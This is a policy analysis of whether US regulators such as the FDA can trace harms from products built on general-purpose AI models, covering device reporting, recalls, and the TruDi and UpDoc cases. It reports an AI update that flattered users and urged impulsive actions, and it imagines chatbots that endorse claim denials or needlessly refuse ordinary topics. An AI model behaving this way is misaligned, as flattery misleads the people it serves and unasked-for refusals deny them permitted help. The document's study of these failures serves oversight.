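# Can sector regulators catch general-purpose model failures that surface in their domain?

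## What does it take to trace a harm back to the model underneath a product?

A general-purpose AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is one that a company trains on broad data and that other people can use for many tasks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and many research papers call such a model a foundation model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these models from older AI by how companies train them. To build a task-specific system, such as a program that looks for tumours on X-rays, a company starts with the task and with examples whose right answers it knows. To build a language model, a company hides random words in a vast amount of text and trains the model to fill the gaps. This training isn't specific to medicine or insurance, but the finished model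 can summarise a patient's notes, draft a letter refusing a claim or answer a shopper's question about refunds, and the company that trained it may know about none of these uses.

Other organisations come between the company that trains a model and the patient or shopper. The model developer trains and supplies the model. A product maker uses it to build a product, such as a program that writes up a doctor's consultation, and a deployer, such as a hospital, an insurer or a shop, uses that product. Much of the literature uses the terms "upstream" and "downstream" developers instead. One company can have more than one of these roles. For example, OpenAI trains the GPT models and also makes ChatGPT.

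Many product makers pay for access to a model through an application programming interface (API). The product sends text to servers run by the model developer or a cloud company and gets the model's output back, so the product maker never holds the model. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, which lets a product maker run a copy on machines it chooses. The choice matters for tracing because, with an API, the model developer can change or retire a version, and the product maker sees only the inputs and outputs. A copy stays the same until the product maker alters it, but the model developer may never learn that the product exists. Either way, the product maker can write standing instructions for the model, connect it to documents, or fine-tune it (train it further on examples from the field in question).

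Real chains are often longer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) collects publicly reported ties between AI organisations from November 2022 to October 2026. In one entry, ByteDance gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud business. In another, IBM rents OpenAI's models when its clients' applications need a larger one, so two companies, the client and IBM, can stand between a user and OpenAI, and only some of the applications use an OpenAI model. Among the 1,204 companies with ties that concern models, the best-connected tenth account for about 85% of those ties. The exact figure deserves little weight, because it counts reported relationships rather than sales and the search started from 36 large model providers, but it is hard to doubt that many products rely on few models.

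Who should answer for a failure is disputed, at least in medicine. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that healthcare provider groups were lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible, arguing that the makers of the tools can best evaluate them. Vaidya's *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026) reported that a few days later the American Medical Association assigned separate duties to physicians, healthcare organisations and AI developers. "Developer" is ambiguous here, since it can mean the company that makes the product or the company that supplies the underlying model.

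### What the agencies can do

In the United States, reports of a harm usually go to a sector regulator, an agency responsible for one field or type of conduct rather than for AI in general.

The FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. It deals mainly with manufacturers. It can require evidence from them before many devices go on sale, make them report deaths and serious injuries, inspect them, and order recalls in serious cases.

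The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the federal health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, and oversees Medicaid, which the states run for people on low incomes. As a payer, CMS sets the conditions under which hospitals and private Medicare plans receive federal money. It audits these hospitals and plans and can fine a plan or end its contract, but its rules affect a software vendor only through the hospital or insurer that bought the software.

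The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive practices in most of the economy, with exceptions such as banks. It does not approve products before sale. According to its memo on its own authority (FTC, 2025), it can compel a company to hand over documents and answer questions in writing, order it to stop a practice, ask a court for an injunction, and seek penalties when a company breaks an order or a trade rule.

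The FDA usually deals with the product maker, and CMS with the deployer. Only the FTC has a general power to question almost any company, including the model developer. Several agencies can also oversee a single product at once. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) gives the British example of a tool that checks lung X-rays for cancer and contains another company's voice-recognition model. One regulator assesses the tool's safety, another looks at the patient data, and a third inspects the hospital's care.

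### Where a failure can start

Detection means noticing that a product is causing harm or failing in a recurring way. Attribution means establishing which part of the supply chain caused the failure, including whether it was the model. An agency can manage the first and fail at the second. A hundred complaints about a note-writing program that invents drug allergies would show that the program is dangerous, and would leave open where the inventions come from. The candidates are these:

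| Where the fault lies | Who controls it | Which other products would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Model developer | All products on that version, though perhaps in different ways |
| A model update | Model developer with an API; product maker with its own copy | Products that have moved to the new version |
| The servers | Whoever runs the model | Products whose requests pass through the faulty machines |
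| The product's instructions, settings and data sources | Product maker | Usually none |
| The deployer's setup | Hospital, insurer or shop | None, though other sites may repeat the mistake |
| The user | The person who types the request or acts on the answer | Scattered cases |

The company that trained a model may not see its faults as faults. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, imagine a retailer whose customer-service chatbot refuses to discuss cleaning products or BB guns because the model's developer trained it to avoid those subjects for safety. A product maker can sometimes remove such behaviour with further training. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) studied models whose developer had built in one notion of fairness and found that further training could undo it, but only by sacrificing other things the product maker wanted.

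The best-documented case of a faulty update is OpenAI's. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well in the company's standard tests and in a small trial with users. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It did not announce the change beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. It began restoring the old version within three days. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the sycophancy.

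Faults in the systems that run a model can make its answers worse even when the model itself hasn't changed. In August and early September 2025, three such bugs affected Claude. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one of them from 5 August to 4 September and lists the API among the affected services, so other companies' products were exposed too. At the worst hour, on 31 August, one bug affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The symptoms differed between hardware platforms, and Anthropic described the result as "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". A product maker who had recorded the correct model version would still not have been able to explain the problem from that record.

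Users can also blame the model for a fault in the product. In March and April 2026, people complained that Claude had become worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code, its programming product, and in related tools. The company had lowered the default for how long the model reasons; a bug kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions; and a new instruction told the model to keep its answers short. The API was unaffected. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic began to investigate in early March, could not reproduce the problems at first, and reversed the last change on 20 April. It found the harmful instruction by removing lines from the prompt and measuring the effect of each, which revealed a 3% drop on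 one test.

Conditions for tracing the cause were close to ideal in this case. One company owned the model, the servers and the product, and had every incentive to find the cause, but it still took weeks. An agency has none of those advantages and usually has to question several firms.

Tracing a harm gets harder once the product leaves its maker. A hospital may connect a sound product to an out-of-date drug list, or a doctor may sign a summary without reading it. Several organisations may also have written instructions for the same model without seeing each other's. *Position is Power* (2025) uses the example of a model that begins to show bias against some group. In that case, a company in the chain cannot tell whether the cause is its own instructions, someone else's earlier ones, or the combination.

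### From harm to remedy

For a regulator to catch a failure in a model, all of the following have to happen.

1. Someone recognises the harm.
2. That person suspects the AI.
3. That person reports it to an agency with authority.
4. The report names the model and its version.
5. Someone pools the reports across products.
6. Someone tests whether the model was the cause.
7. Someone with the power to do so orders a fix.

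The early steps depend on people who know very little about the system. A patient whose insurer refuses a treatment gets a letter and may have no idea that software was involved. People who do suspect the AI may report it to an organisation that cannot act. ECRI, a non-profit patient-safety organisation, has opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Its network may well help people notice problems, but ECRI cannot order a company to do anything.

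Step 4 requires a fact that the reporter often cannot get. A nurse knows the product's name from the screen, but not necessarily the model's. The hospital may know no more. Hopkins and colleagues point out that an update to the underlying model can introduce new errors into a product without the deploying organisation knowing about the change or being able to reverse it. Steps 5 and 6 require statistics, experiments and access to records. The last step requires an agency with authority over the company that can make the repair, and after a model failure, the agency may never have dealt with that company.

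An invented example gives a feel for the losses along the way. Suppose that a flaw in one model leads to 1,000 harmful events. People report 10% of them. Of those reports 25% mention AI, and of the ones that mention AI 20% name the model:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 5

That leaves five reports. If they are spread over three agencies, each might hold no more than two. The percentages are made up, but the rates multiply in real cases too, which limits what improving any one rate can achieve. If every report that mentions AI also named the model, the total would rise from 5 to 25. Doubling one of the three rates would yield 10 reports, and doubling all three would yield 40.

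Detecting a problem from the same numbers is much easier. A hundred reports reached some agency or other, and if they all concerned one product, an attentive official would probably notice. Even then, the five reports that name the model are a poor basis for attributing the problem to it, since people named Claude in the spring of 2026 when the problem was in Claude Code.

### Why a shared model is harder than a faulty product

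If the same 1,000 events are spread evenly over 50 products that all run on the flawed model, each product accounts for 20 events and two reports. On average, one report mentions AI for every two products, and at most five of the 50 products have any report that names the model. The total harm and the number of reports are the same as before, but no product stands out because the agencies have filed the reports under 50 different product names.

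The reports may not resemble each other either. OpenAI's sycophantic update went to ChatGPT, but suppose a similar change reached other companies' products through an API. A symptom checker might start agreeing with patients who are sure their chest pain is nothing. An insurer's review tool might endorse whatever decision the reviewer has drafted, including denials. A shop's chatbot might promise refunds to customers who insist on them. The FDA might hear of a missed diagnosis, CMS of wrongful denials and the FTC of broken promises, and it would be hard to see that they shared a cause. The products might also fail at different times, since some makers would still be using the old version.

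Knowledge is similarly scattered. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, observe that companies that modify a model may know too little about it to identify the risks they add, while its original developer cannot predict every modification. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that firms in a supply chain keep what they know of the risks to themselves, most likely to protect confidentiality, and that some risks arise from how the parts interact and appear only in use. Hopkins and colleagues add that there is no standard method for auditing or tracing a fault across several companies.

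Wang and colleagues go further and argue that once a product maker has fine-tuned a model, adapted it and built it into something larger, a court can no longer cleanly separate the model from the product. The American product liability rule for components assumes that a court can. Under that rule, broadly, the supplier of a component is liable for an injury only if the component itself was defective, if building it into the product made it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial role in building it in. Wang and colleagues argue that a court dealing with an adapted model instead has to reconstruct who changed what and how each change bears on the harm.

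That seems right for fine-tuned models but too strong for many products that use an API. In those products, the model's weights are the same for every customer, so an investigator can in principle send the same request to the same version with and without the product maker's instructions, much as Anthropic did with its own. The obstacle is getting access to the original request, the instructions, the documents that the product supplied and a version that still runs, because a different company may hold each one.

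Sharing a model does have one advantage for tracing harm. If 50 unrelated products go wrong after the same update, the coincidence is a stronger clue than any single product could give, provided that someone is looking at all 50. Brown argues that organisations which spot a problem also need a way to report it back up the chain to the supplier best placed to fix it. Without one, an agency can order a product off the market while 49 others go on using the model that caused the harm.

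## What do the FDA's device reports reveal about AI failures?

In medicine, the main record of products that go wrong is the FDA's collection of medical device reports, which companies and hospitals must file when a device may have hurt someone. The public has read these reports for decades in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The reporting rules, in Part 803 of the FDA's regulations, date from 1995. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that the system developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants. The FDA later extended it to the software inside machines and then to software that counts as a medical device by itself. The rules cover an AI product only if it is legally a medical device, and many of the AI tools in hospitals are not.

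### Who has to report, and how fast

Most of the duty to report falls on manufacturers, who must tell the FDA when their device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Bad design, poor labelling and user error can all make an event reportable, so a manufacturer may still have to report an event when the device worked as built. The FDA's *Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices Under Emergency Use Authorization (EUA)* gives the deadline as 30 days after the manufacturer becomes aware of the event, or five days if someone has to act to prevent a risk of substantial harm to public health.

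Hospitals and nursing homes have a lighter reporting duty. They must report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, and a serious injury to the manufacturer, but they do not have to report malfunctions. Doctors' offices do not have to report anything. Patients and clinicians may file reports voluntarily.

Manufacturers write most of the reports. Between January 2015 and October 2021, the FDA received 266 reports on 25 devices that demonstrably use machine learning. Manufacturers filed 241 of them, hospitals and similar facilities filed 11, and volunteers filed 14. The manufacturer is normally the company that makes the device, so if a general-purpose model in the device fails, the company that has to explain the failure is usually one that pays to use the model and didn't build it.

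### What a report records

Mandatory reports use Form 3500A, which combines a free-text description with identifying details and codes. The FDA's *How to Code an MDR Adverse Event Report* sets out which codes each reporter must enter. Hospitals and importers enter at least one code each for the device problem, the component involved, the patient's symptoms and the consequences for the patient. Manufacturers also enter codes for how they investigated, what they found and what they concluded.

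| Part of the report | What goes in it | What it can show about an underlying AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Device details | Brand name, manufacturer, model number, device identifier | Which product failed ("model number" means the model of the device) |
| Description | The event in the reporter's own words | The AI model and its version, if the reporter knows them and writes them down |
| Problem code | What went wrong, such as a false negative result | Nothing |
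| Component code | The part involved, such as a battery or software | That the fault involved software |
| Investigation codes | The manufacturer's methods, findings and conclusion | That training was at fault, but not whose model it was |
| Patient codes | Symptoms and consequences | Nothing |

The FDA's device report form has no field for the AI model or its version. The closest is the unique device identifier, which for stand-alone software can include the product's version. But when a developer changes a model that the product uses through an API, the product's version number may stay the same.

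The FDA has revised the form often enough that it could have added a field for AI. The FDA's *eMDR System Enhancements*, which lists the changes to electronic reporting since 2017, includes new fields for combination products, devices serviced by a third party, related reports and a second device identifier, but none for AI.

The codes are a little more up to date. They come from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators agree on common terms. IMDRF (2026) includes worked examples for training people who file reports, one of which involves an AI program that reads chest X-rays. The program failed to flag pneumonia in a 73-year-old patient with chronic lung disease, who then needed intensive care. The investigation found that the training data contained too few elderly patients with other illnesses, so the program mistook certain cloudy patches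 for normal variation. The sample answer uses one code for an AI training or validation problem and another for a cause traced to AI training. The FDA says each of its codes corresponds to a single IMDRF code, so manufacturers in the United States can record the same finding.

In the example, the fault appeared only in version 2.3 of the software, after an update to improve the detection of other conditions. This is probably the most valuable fact in the case for anyone tracing a failure, but there is no code for it, and the component is coded only as "Computer Software".

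The example also assumes that someone can examine the training data, but a product maker that rents a general-purpose model doesn't have that data. It might honestly enter the code meaning that the cause was linked to the device but couldn't be traced further, and the FDA would learn nothing about the model from even a thousand reports with that code. A hospital that suspected the AI couldn't enter a finding, because its part of the form has no investigation codes.

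More precise codes do not seem to be coming. The IMDRF (2026) release notes list no new terms for device problems, but they do list four new components, all in the group that contains balloons, catheters and tubes.

### What has arrived so far

Babic and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of the reports manufacturers have filed about AI devices. They linked 823 FDA-cleared devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

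A few products account for most of the 943 reports. A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes has 319, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor has 275. Babic and colleagues say that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their own breakdown by product type doesn't support the 98% figure. The four largest types have 776 reports, or 82%, and since a device normally belongs to one type, four devices can't have more than that.

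These devices aren't necessarily the worst. Babic and colleagues suggest that their makers may simply be more diligent about reporting. The reports don't give failure rates, because nobody knows how often people use each device. Manufacturers can also group some malfunctions into a single summary report, so even the number of events is uncertain. One remote heart-rate monitoring system has only two reports, but in both cases it failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

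About 91% of the 943 reports are classed as malfunctions, compared with 77% for other devices. Two are classed as deaths, both of users of the Dario glucose monitor. In one, a woman phoned the company in November 2018 to report her husband's death, which the company later recorded as unrelated to the device. In the other, the user had many health problems and nothing pointed to the monitor. In a case from January 2019 classed as an injury, HeartFlow's software for analysing blood flow to the heart had given a patient a false negative result, and the company traced the error to one of its analysts. In these cases the category describes what happened to the patient, and readers have to check the text to see whether the device played any part.

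The text doesn't always help, and other details are often missing. The place of the event is missing from all 943 reports, but it is also missing from 90% of reports on devices in general, so this has little to do with AI. Reports on AI devices more often lack the date of the event (32%, against 22% for all devices) and the reporter's occupation (30%, against 13%). Some manufacturers tried to find out more. In one case, DarioHealth noted that the user had refused to go through the problem with its staff.

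The missing dates are a particular problem for general-purpose models, because without them outsiders can't tell whether several products began to fail after the same update.

Most manufacturer reports about AI devices concern something other than the AI. Of the 266 reports from 2015 to 2021, 184 concern a single mammography machine. About 82% of the 266 involve problems getting data into the device, and most of those describe mechanical trouble, such as scanner arms that moved without a command or machines that wouldn't start. Only 25 describe an error in the algorithm. Another 18 concern how people used the device, and these were much more likely to involve harm (10 of the 18, compared with 33 of the other 248).

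In five of those 18 reports, a consumer heart monitor showed a normal rhythm while its owner was having a heart attack. The monitor could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks. Because its instructions said so, the manufacturer attributed the events to user error. But at least one owner delayed seeking help because of the reassuring result. A correct output that people predictably misread can be as dangerous as a wrong one, so regulators should arguably take it just as seriously.

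Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, examined more directly whether AI had contributed. Of 429 reports on AI devices, they judged 108 (25%) to be possibly related to AI. Another 148 (about 35%) contained too little information to judge. The 25% isn't directly comparable to the 9% of older reports (25 of 266) that involved algorithm errors, because "possibly related" is a much broader category. If all of the unclear reports were related to AI, the share would rise to 60%, and if many of the possible cases turned out to have other causes, it would fall well below 25%. That range is too wide to show even whether AI is a major or a minor cause of trouble in AI devices.

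### Why an AI device can fail without a malfunction

Babic and colleagues use an example to show why a system that collects reports about individual patients can miss faults that exist only across a group. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, it would be odd to call this a malfunction, since an 80% prediction leaves a one-in-five chance of that result. But if the device gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, and someone would need all 100 predictions and diagnoses to see this.

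Drift, a fault of this kind, is a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions come to differ from the data on which a company trained its model. In covariate shift, the patients change, as when a device that learned from obese younger men is used to assess older men who are not obese. In concept drift, the relation between the patient's characteristics and the illness changes, so the same readings mean something different. A tool for deciding which patients to admit might work well across a general hospital and then do badly in intensive care. In both kinds of drift, the software keeps applying the rule it learned, so there is no particular day on which it stops working.

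Poor performance in a subgroup can hide in the same way, even when a device meets its specification exactly. Take an invented device that promises to find 90% of cases of a disease. Among 1,000 people with the disease, 900 belong to a majority group and 100 to a minority. The device finds 828 cases in the first group and 72 in the second:

828 + 72 = 900, or 90% of 1,000

The device misses one case in ten overall, as expected according to its instructions, but it misses 28% of cases in the minority and only 8% in the majority. A doctor who comes across one of the missed cases has no reason to think it unusual, because some misses are expected.

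Babic and colleagues conclude that the FDA's categories have no good place for these problems. That is largely right, but the chest X-ray example is a partial exception. If a missed diagnosis leads to a serious injury, the manufacturer may have to report it even if it doesn't consider the miss a malfunction, and an investigation can then uncover a biased training set. But a pattern of missed diagnoses doesn't itself trigger a report. Part 803 doesn't require the manufacturer to report anything until a patient has been seriously harmed and someone has connected that harm with the device.

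An AI tool can also fail by being useless. Doctors in an emergency department who find it useless may just stop looking at it. Babic and colleagues point out that neither the doctors nor the manufacturer would normally think to report this.

### Recalls that no report foreshadowed

Recalls offer a partial check on the reports, because a company recalls a device only when it has a problem that needs correcting. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and August 2024, and found that companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%). The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, which doesn't measure how quickly anyone noticed a problem once it appeared.

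Ren and colleagues searched for warnings in MAUDE and in a collection of manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries:

| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Both databases | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (3%) |

The search found no report in either database for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, and none in MAUDE for 29. The number of recalls without a prior public warning may be higher, because some reports on the other devices may have arrived after the recall. It may also be a little lower, because the search relied on device and manufacturer names, which reporters don't always write the same way.

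A manufacturer can still find a fault in its own tests, or in complaints too minor to report, and recall the device on its own initiative, as it should. But the public reports played no visible part in such recalls, and an agency that relied on those reports to find failing AI would have missed most of the devices that manufacturers thought needed fixing.

The reports may still help predict recalls. Half the devices that appeared in both databases were recalled, compared with 3% of those that appeared in neither. After allowing for other differences, Ren and colleagues found that problems with how people used a device roughly tripled the hazard of a recall, as did reports coded "insufficient information". Reports that don't identify what went wrong may therefore be among the better warnings. But the estimates are imprecise because there were only 43 recalls, and both ranges run from slightly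 below no effect to more than a tenfold increase.

Most products built on a general-purpose model would count as stand-alone software, the group with the fewest recalls. Companies recalled 2% of stand-alone software products, compared with 12% of devices that combine software with hardware. Software may well be safer, or its failures may go unnoticed more often, since a program that overlooks a tumour is much harder to notice than a scanner arm that swings into a patient. These data can't separate the two explanations.

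### The dispute over TruDi

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the software. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts* (Reuters, 2026) compares the reports the FDA received before and after the change. In the roughly three years before the change, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Between the change and November 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, in which at least 10 people were reportedly injured.

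Most of these injuries allegedly happened after the system misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both sued in Texas, arguing that the AI had contributed to their injuries.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to the injuries.

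The rate of reports rose about ninefold, from eight in three years (fewer than three a year) to 100 in about four years (about 25 a year). But the reports don't include the number of operations, and if surgeons also did nine times as many with TruDi, the risk per operation would be the same. Lawsuits and publicity may also have encouraged people to report, and a manufacturer can change how strictly it applies the reporting rules.

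Even a proven rise in risk would not show whether the AI caused it. A navigation system has to match the patient's scan to the patient's head and then track the instruments, and an error in either step could also make an instrument appear in the wrong place on the screen. To compare operations with and without the AI, an investigator would want to know which software version ran in each operation, whether the surgeon was using the AI features, and what the system's logs recorded. The standard report has no fields for most of this information.

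Integra is right that the reports don't establish the cause. But the same argument would apply to almost any device with almost any number of reports, so it does little to clear TruDi. The reports are best read as a signal, a pattern strong enough to justify an investigation. An investigator could get everything needed from one company and the hospitals that use its product. If the device relied on a rented general-purpose model, the investigator would also need a second company's records.

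### How far this applies to general-purpose models

These studies mostly concern AI that does one job, such as reading a scan or measuring blood sugar. The data end in 2023 for Babic and colleagues and in August 2024 for Ren and colleagues, too early for products built on large language models to have made up much of either sample. The figures therefore can't show how often such products fail, and the small number of reports about them doesn't mean they are safe.

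The form's limits would also apply to a product built on a general-purpose model, because its reports would use the same fields and the same definition of a reportable event. That definition may be harder to apply to such a product. A program that looks for pneumonia has a stated task and a measured error rate, so people can at least argue about whether it performed as intended, but a program that answers doctors' questions in ordinary language may receive questions that its maker never tested. The FDA is still working out how to regulate these products. Its *CDRH New* (2026) lists a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, with a request for comments, dated 18 August 2026.

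Reports about individual patients might work better for language models than for the older devices in one respect. If a program writes a penicillin allergy into the notes of a patient who has never had one, a single chart is enough to prove the mistake, so no one has to compare 100 predictions with 100 diagnoses. Omissions are harder to detect. If a program left out chest pain slightly more often when summarising women's records, each note would look normal, and only a comparison across many patients would reveal the fault.

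### What AEMS has changed

In March 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform to replace seven older databases that together received about 6 million reports a year on drugs, vaccines, devices, food and other products. At launch, the FDA said AEMS would replace MAUDE in May.

That date slipped. On 15 July 2026, The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still used MAUDE for June's device reports. The FDA then scheduled electronic device reporting to move to AEMS on 27 July, after a shutdown of several days. Its notice does not confirm that the move took place.

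AEMS changes very little for the companies that file reports. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's briefing for manufacturers, reporting duties are unchanged and the FDA is only withdrawing some country and event codes. The format of electronic reports also stays the same, so AEMS, like MAUDE, doesn't collect the name or version of an AI model.

AEMS should make device reports much easier to search than MAUDE did. Boldrick and Fitzgerald (2026) report in *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring* that MAUDE let users search only the past ten years, returned at most 500 records at a time, and offered only a fraction of a report's fields as search terms. Morgan Lewis expects AEMS to include reports back to 1986 and let users sort and chart them. New reports should also appear almost immediately. The FDA plans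 to keep consumer complaints and whistleblowers' submissions on the same platform, and describes "comprehensive cross-product surveillance" as one of the platform's purposes.

That last aim matters when many products share a model. With AEMS, an analyst could look for unrelated devices whose reports increase in the same month, which would have been slow in MAUDE. The search would be imperfect because many reports on AI devices lack a date and manufacturers have up to 30 days to file. Even if the analyst found such a group, the reports would seldom show what the devices had in common.

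## Does the FDA know which model is inside a device, and when it changes?

Device reports rarely identify the model behind a failure, so the FDA would have to identify it another way. The obvious source is the application a company submits before it can sell a device. Most AI devices reach the market through a 510(k), in which the company argues that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The American Hospital Association (AHA) puts the share above 96%, according to the trade magazine 24x7. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device and publishes a summary of the decision.

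### What the public record shows about UpDoc

On 23 December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a phone app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* (2026), by IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug firms, describes UpDoc as the first device software in which patients interact directly with a large language model.

A clinician enters a treatment plan on a website: the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rules for adjusting them, and what to do about certain symptoms. Patients then report their blood sugar, meals, doses and symptoms, either by typing them in or by talking or chatting with the "UpDoc Agent". The app gives them their next dose. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists the agent as a "Conversation Service", separate from a "Clinical Service". The software computes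 the dose from the clinician's settings with deterministic logic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

A language model can affect a dose even if it never chooses one. Suppose a patient says their blood sugar is 118 and the agent records 180. The fixed rules would be applied correctly to the wrong number, and might raise the insulin dose when it should stay the same. By default a single adjustment cannot exceed 20%, so a dose of 20 units could rise to 24 at most. A missed symptom might be worse. UpDoc locks and tells patients to seek medical attention if they report a symptom their plan doesn't cover, but only if the agent records the symptom.

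The split design would let an investigator rerun the fixed rules on the recorded numbers to check whether the calculation was right. If it was, the remaining possible causes would be the clinician's plan and the conversation. To investigate further, they would need the recording or transcript and the identity of the model that processed it.

The public documents don't identify that model. The decision summary never mentions AI or a language model, let alone a supplier or version. It reports that UpDoc submitted software documentation and usability studies, but gives no figure for how accurately the agent records what patients tell it. UpDoc did no clinical testing, according to the clearance letter and company summary that the FDA (2025) published together. The FDA's public *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists the product under "Calculator, Drug Dose".

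UpDoc's clearance includes a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists changes the company may make without a new submission. The decision summary refers to six categories of change but lists only five: default values and definitions, insulin products, dosing features, the interface, and ways of entering data. A new language model isn't among them. But some of the permitted changes could depend on the model. For example, UpDoc is allowed to add Mandarin. If a language model handles the conversation, a version that works well in English may do worse in Mandarin.

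For changes outside the plan, the company first decides for itself whether it needs a new submission. UpDoc could therefore replace the model, conclude in good faith that the change didn't significantly affect safety, and keep the reasoning in its own files. An FDA inspector could read those files later, but the agency wouldn't hear of the change when it happened.

### The list of AI devices and the missing tag

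FDA reviewers may well have known which model UpDoc used, since the FDA warns that its public summaries leave out most of the information an application may contain. But an official who wants to find every device that runs on a particular model would need a searchable record, because one application doesn't show which other devices use that model.

The FDA's public list of AI devices is the nearest thing to a record of which models are inside devices. The agency compiles it mainly by looking for AI terms in devices' public summaries and classifications, and says it isn't comprehensive. This search could easily miss a device like UpDoc, whose decision summary contains no AI terms.

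In July 2025, the FDA said it "will explore methods to identify and tag" devices that incorporate foundation models, including large language models. That is a weak commitment, and the FDA does not appear to have started using a tag since. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* noted that the July update of the FDA's list came nine months after the previous one, and advised readers to check other sources when a product was missing.

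It isn't clear whether the FDA counts UpDoc as a generative AI device. In September 2026, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. That seems to conflict with outside descriptions of UpDoc, and the FDA's definition may explain why. In a November 2024 paper for its advisory committee, the agency defined a generative AI device as one in which generative models are integral, and officials may not regard a model as integral if fixed rules compute the dose. If so, a tag based on that definition would leave out devices whose models can still garble what a patient says.

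The FDA also admits products in other ways. MedTech Dive describes a pilot scheme, TEMPO, that lets companies collect data from real use while exempt from the normal authorisation requirements. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone. A list of only authorised devices would omit that product too.

### What device law asks of a model developer

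The legal definition of a device includes components, but it covers only articles intended for diagnosis, treatment or another medical purpose. A company that trains a model for general use and makes no medical claims about it can therefore argue that it doesn't make a device. That argument would be much weaker if the company marketed the same model for diagnosing pneumonia.

Even when a model is clearly a component of someone else's device, the FDA's regulations place the main duties on the product maker:

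| Duty | Product maker | Model developer that makes no medical claims |
|---|---|---|
| Show before sale that the device is safe and effective | Yes, for most devices of any risk | No |
| Run a quality system and document design changes (Part 820) | Yes | No, though the rule encourages component makers to follow it |
| Report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions (Part 803) | Yes | No, unless the component is itself a device ready for use |
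| Give notice of a change to the component | Must evaluate its own changes | Only if a contract requires it |

The quality rules do reach suppliers indirectly. Since February 2026, Part 820 has incorporated an international standard, ISO 13485, which requires the product maker to evaluate its suppliers and, where applicable, get their written agreement to give notice before making changes. A supplier that breaks this agreement has breached its contract with the product maker, and the FDA would normally take the matter up with the product maker.

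These rules suit physical parts. A company that buys batteries can test each delivery, keep samples and cut open a battery that fails, but a company that rents a model through an API can do none of this. It may also have little bargaining power. A start-up with one device is a small customer for a developer that serves thousands of businesses, so it might have to accept standard terms that leave out some of what device law expects it to obtain.

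*FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Hall Render, advises companies to check whether their contracts cover versioning, audit rights, notice of updates and responses to incidents. This is sensible advice, but the FDA's ability to trace a fault would still depend on what each product maker negotiated.

### What the FDA proposed in August 2026

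On 18 August 2026, the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions about these devices. The paper sets no policy, and the FDA stresses that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency leaves open whether it already has the legal authority for the approaches the paper discusses. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the ideas about devices already on sale may need new authority, while those about testing before sale seem to fit existing processes.

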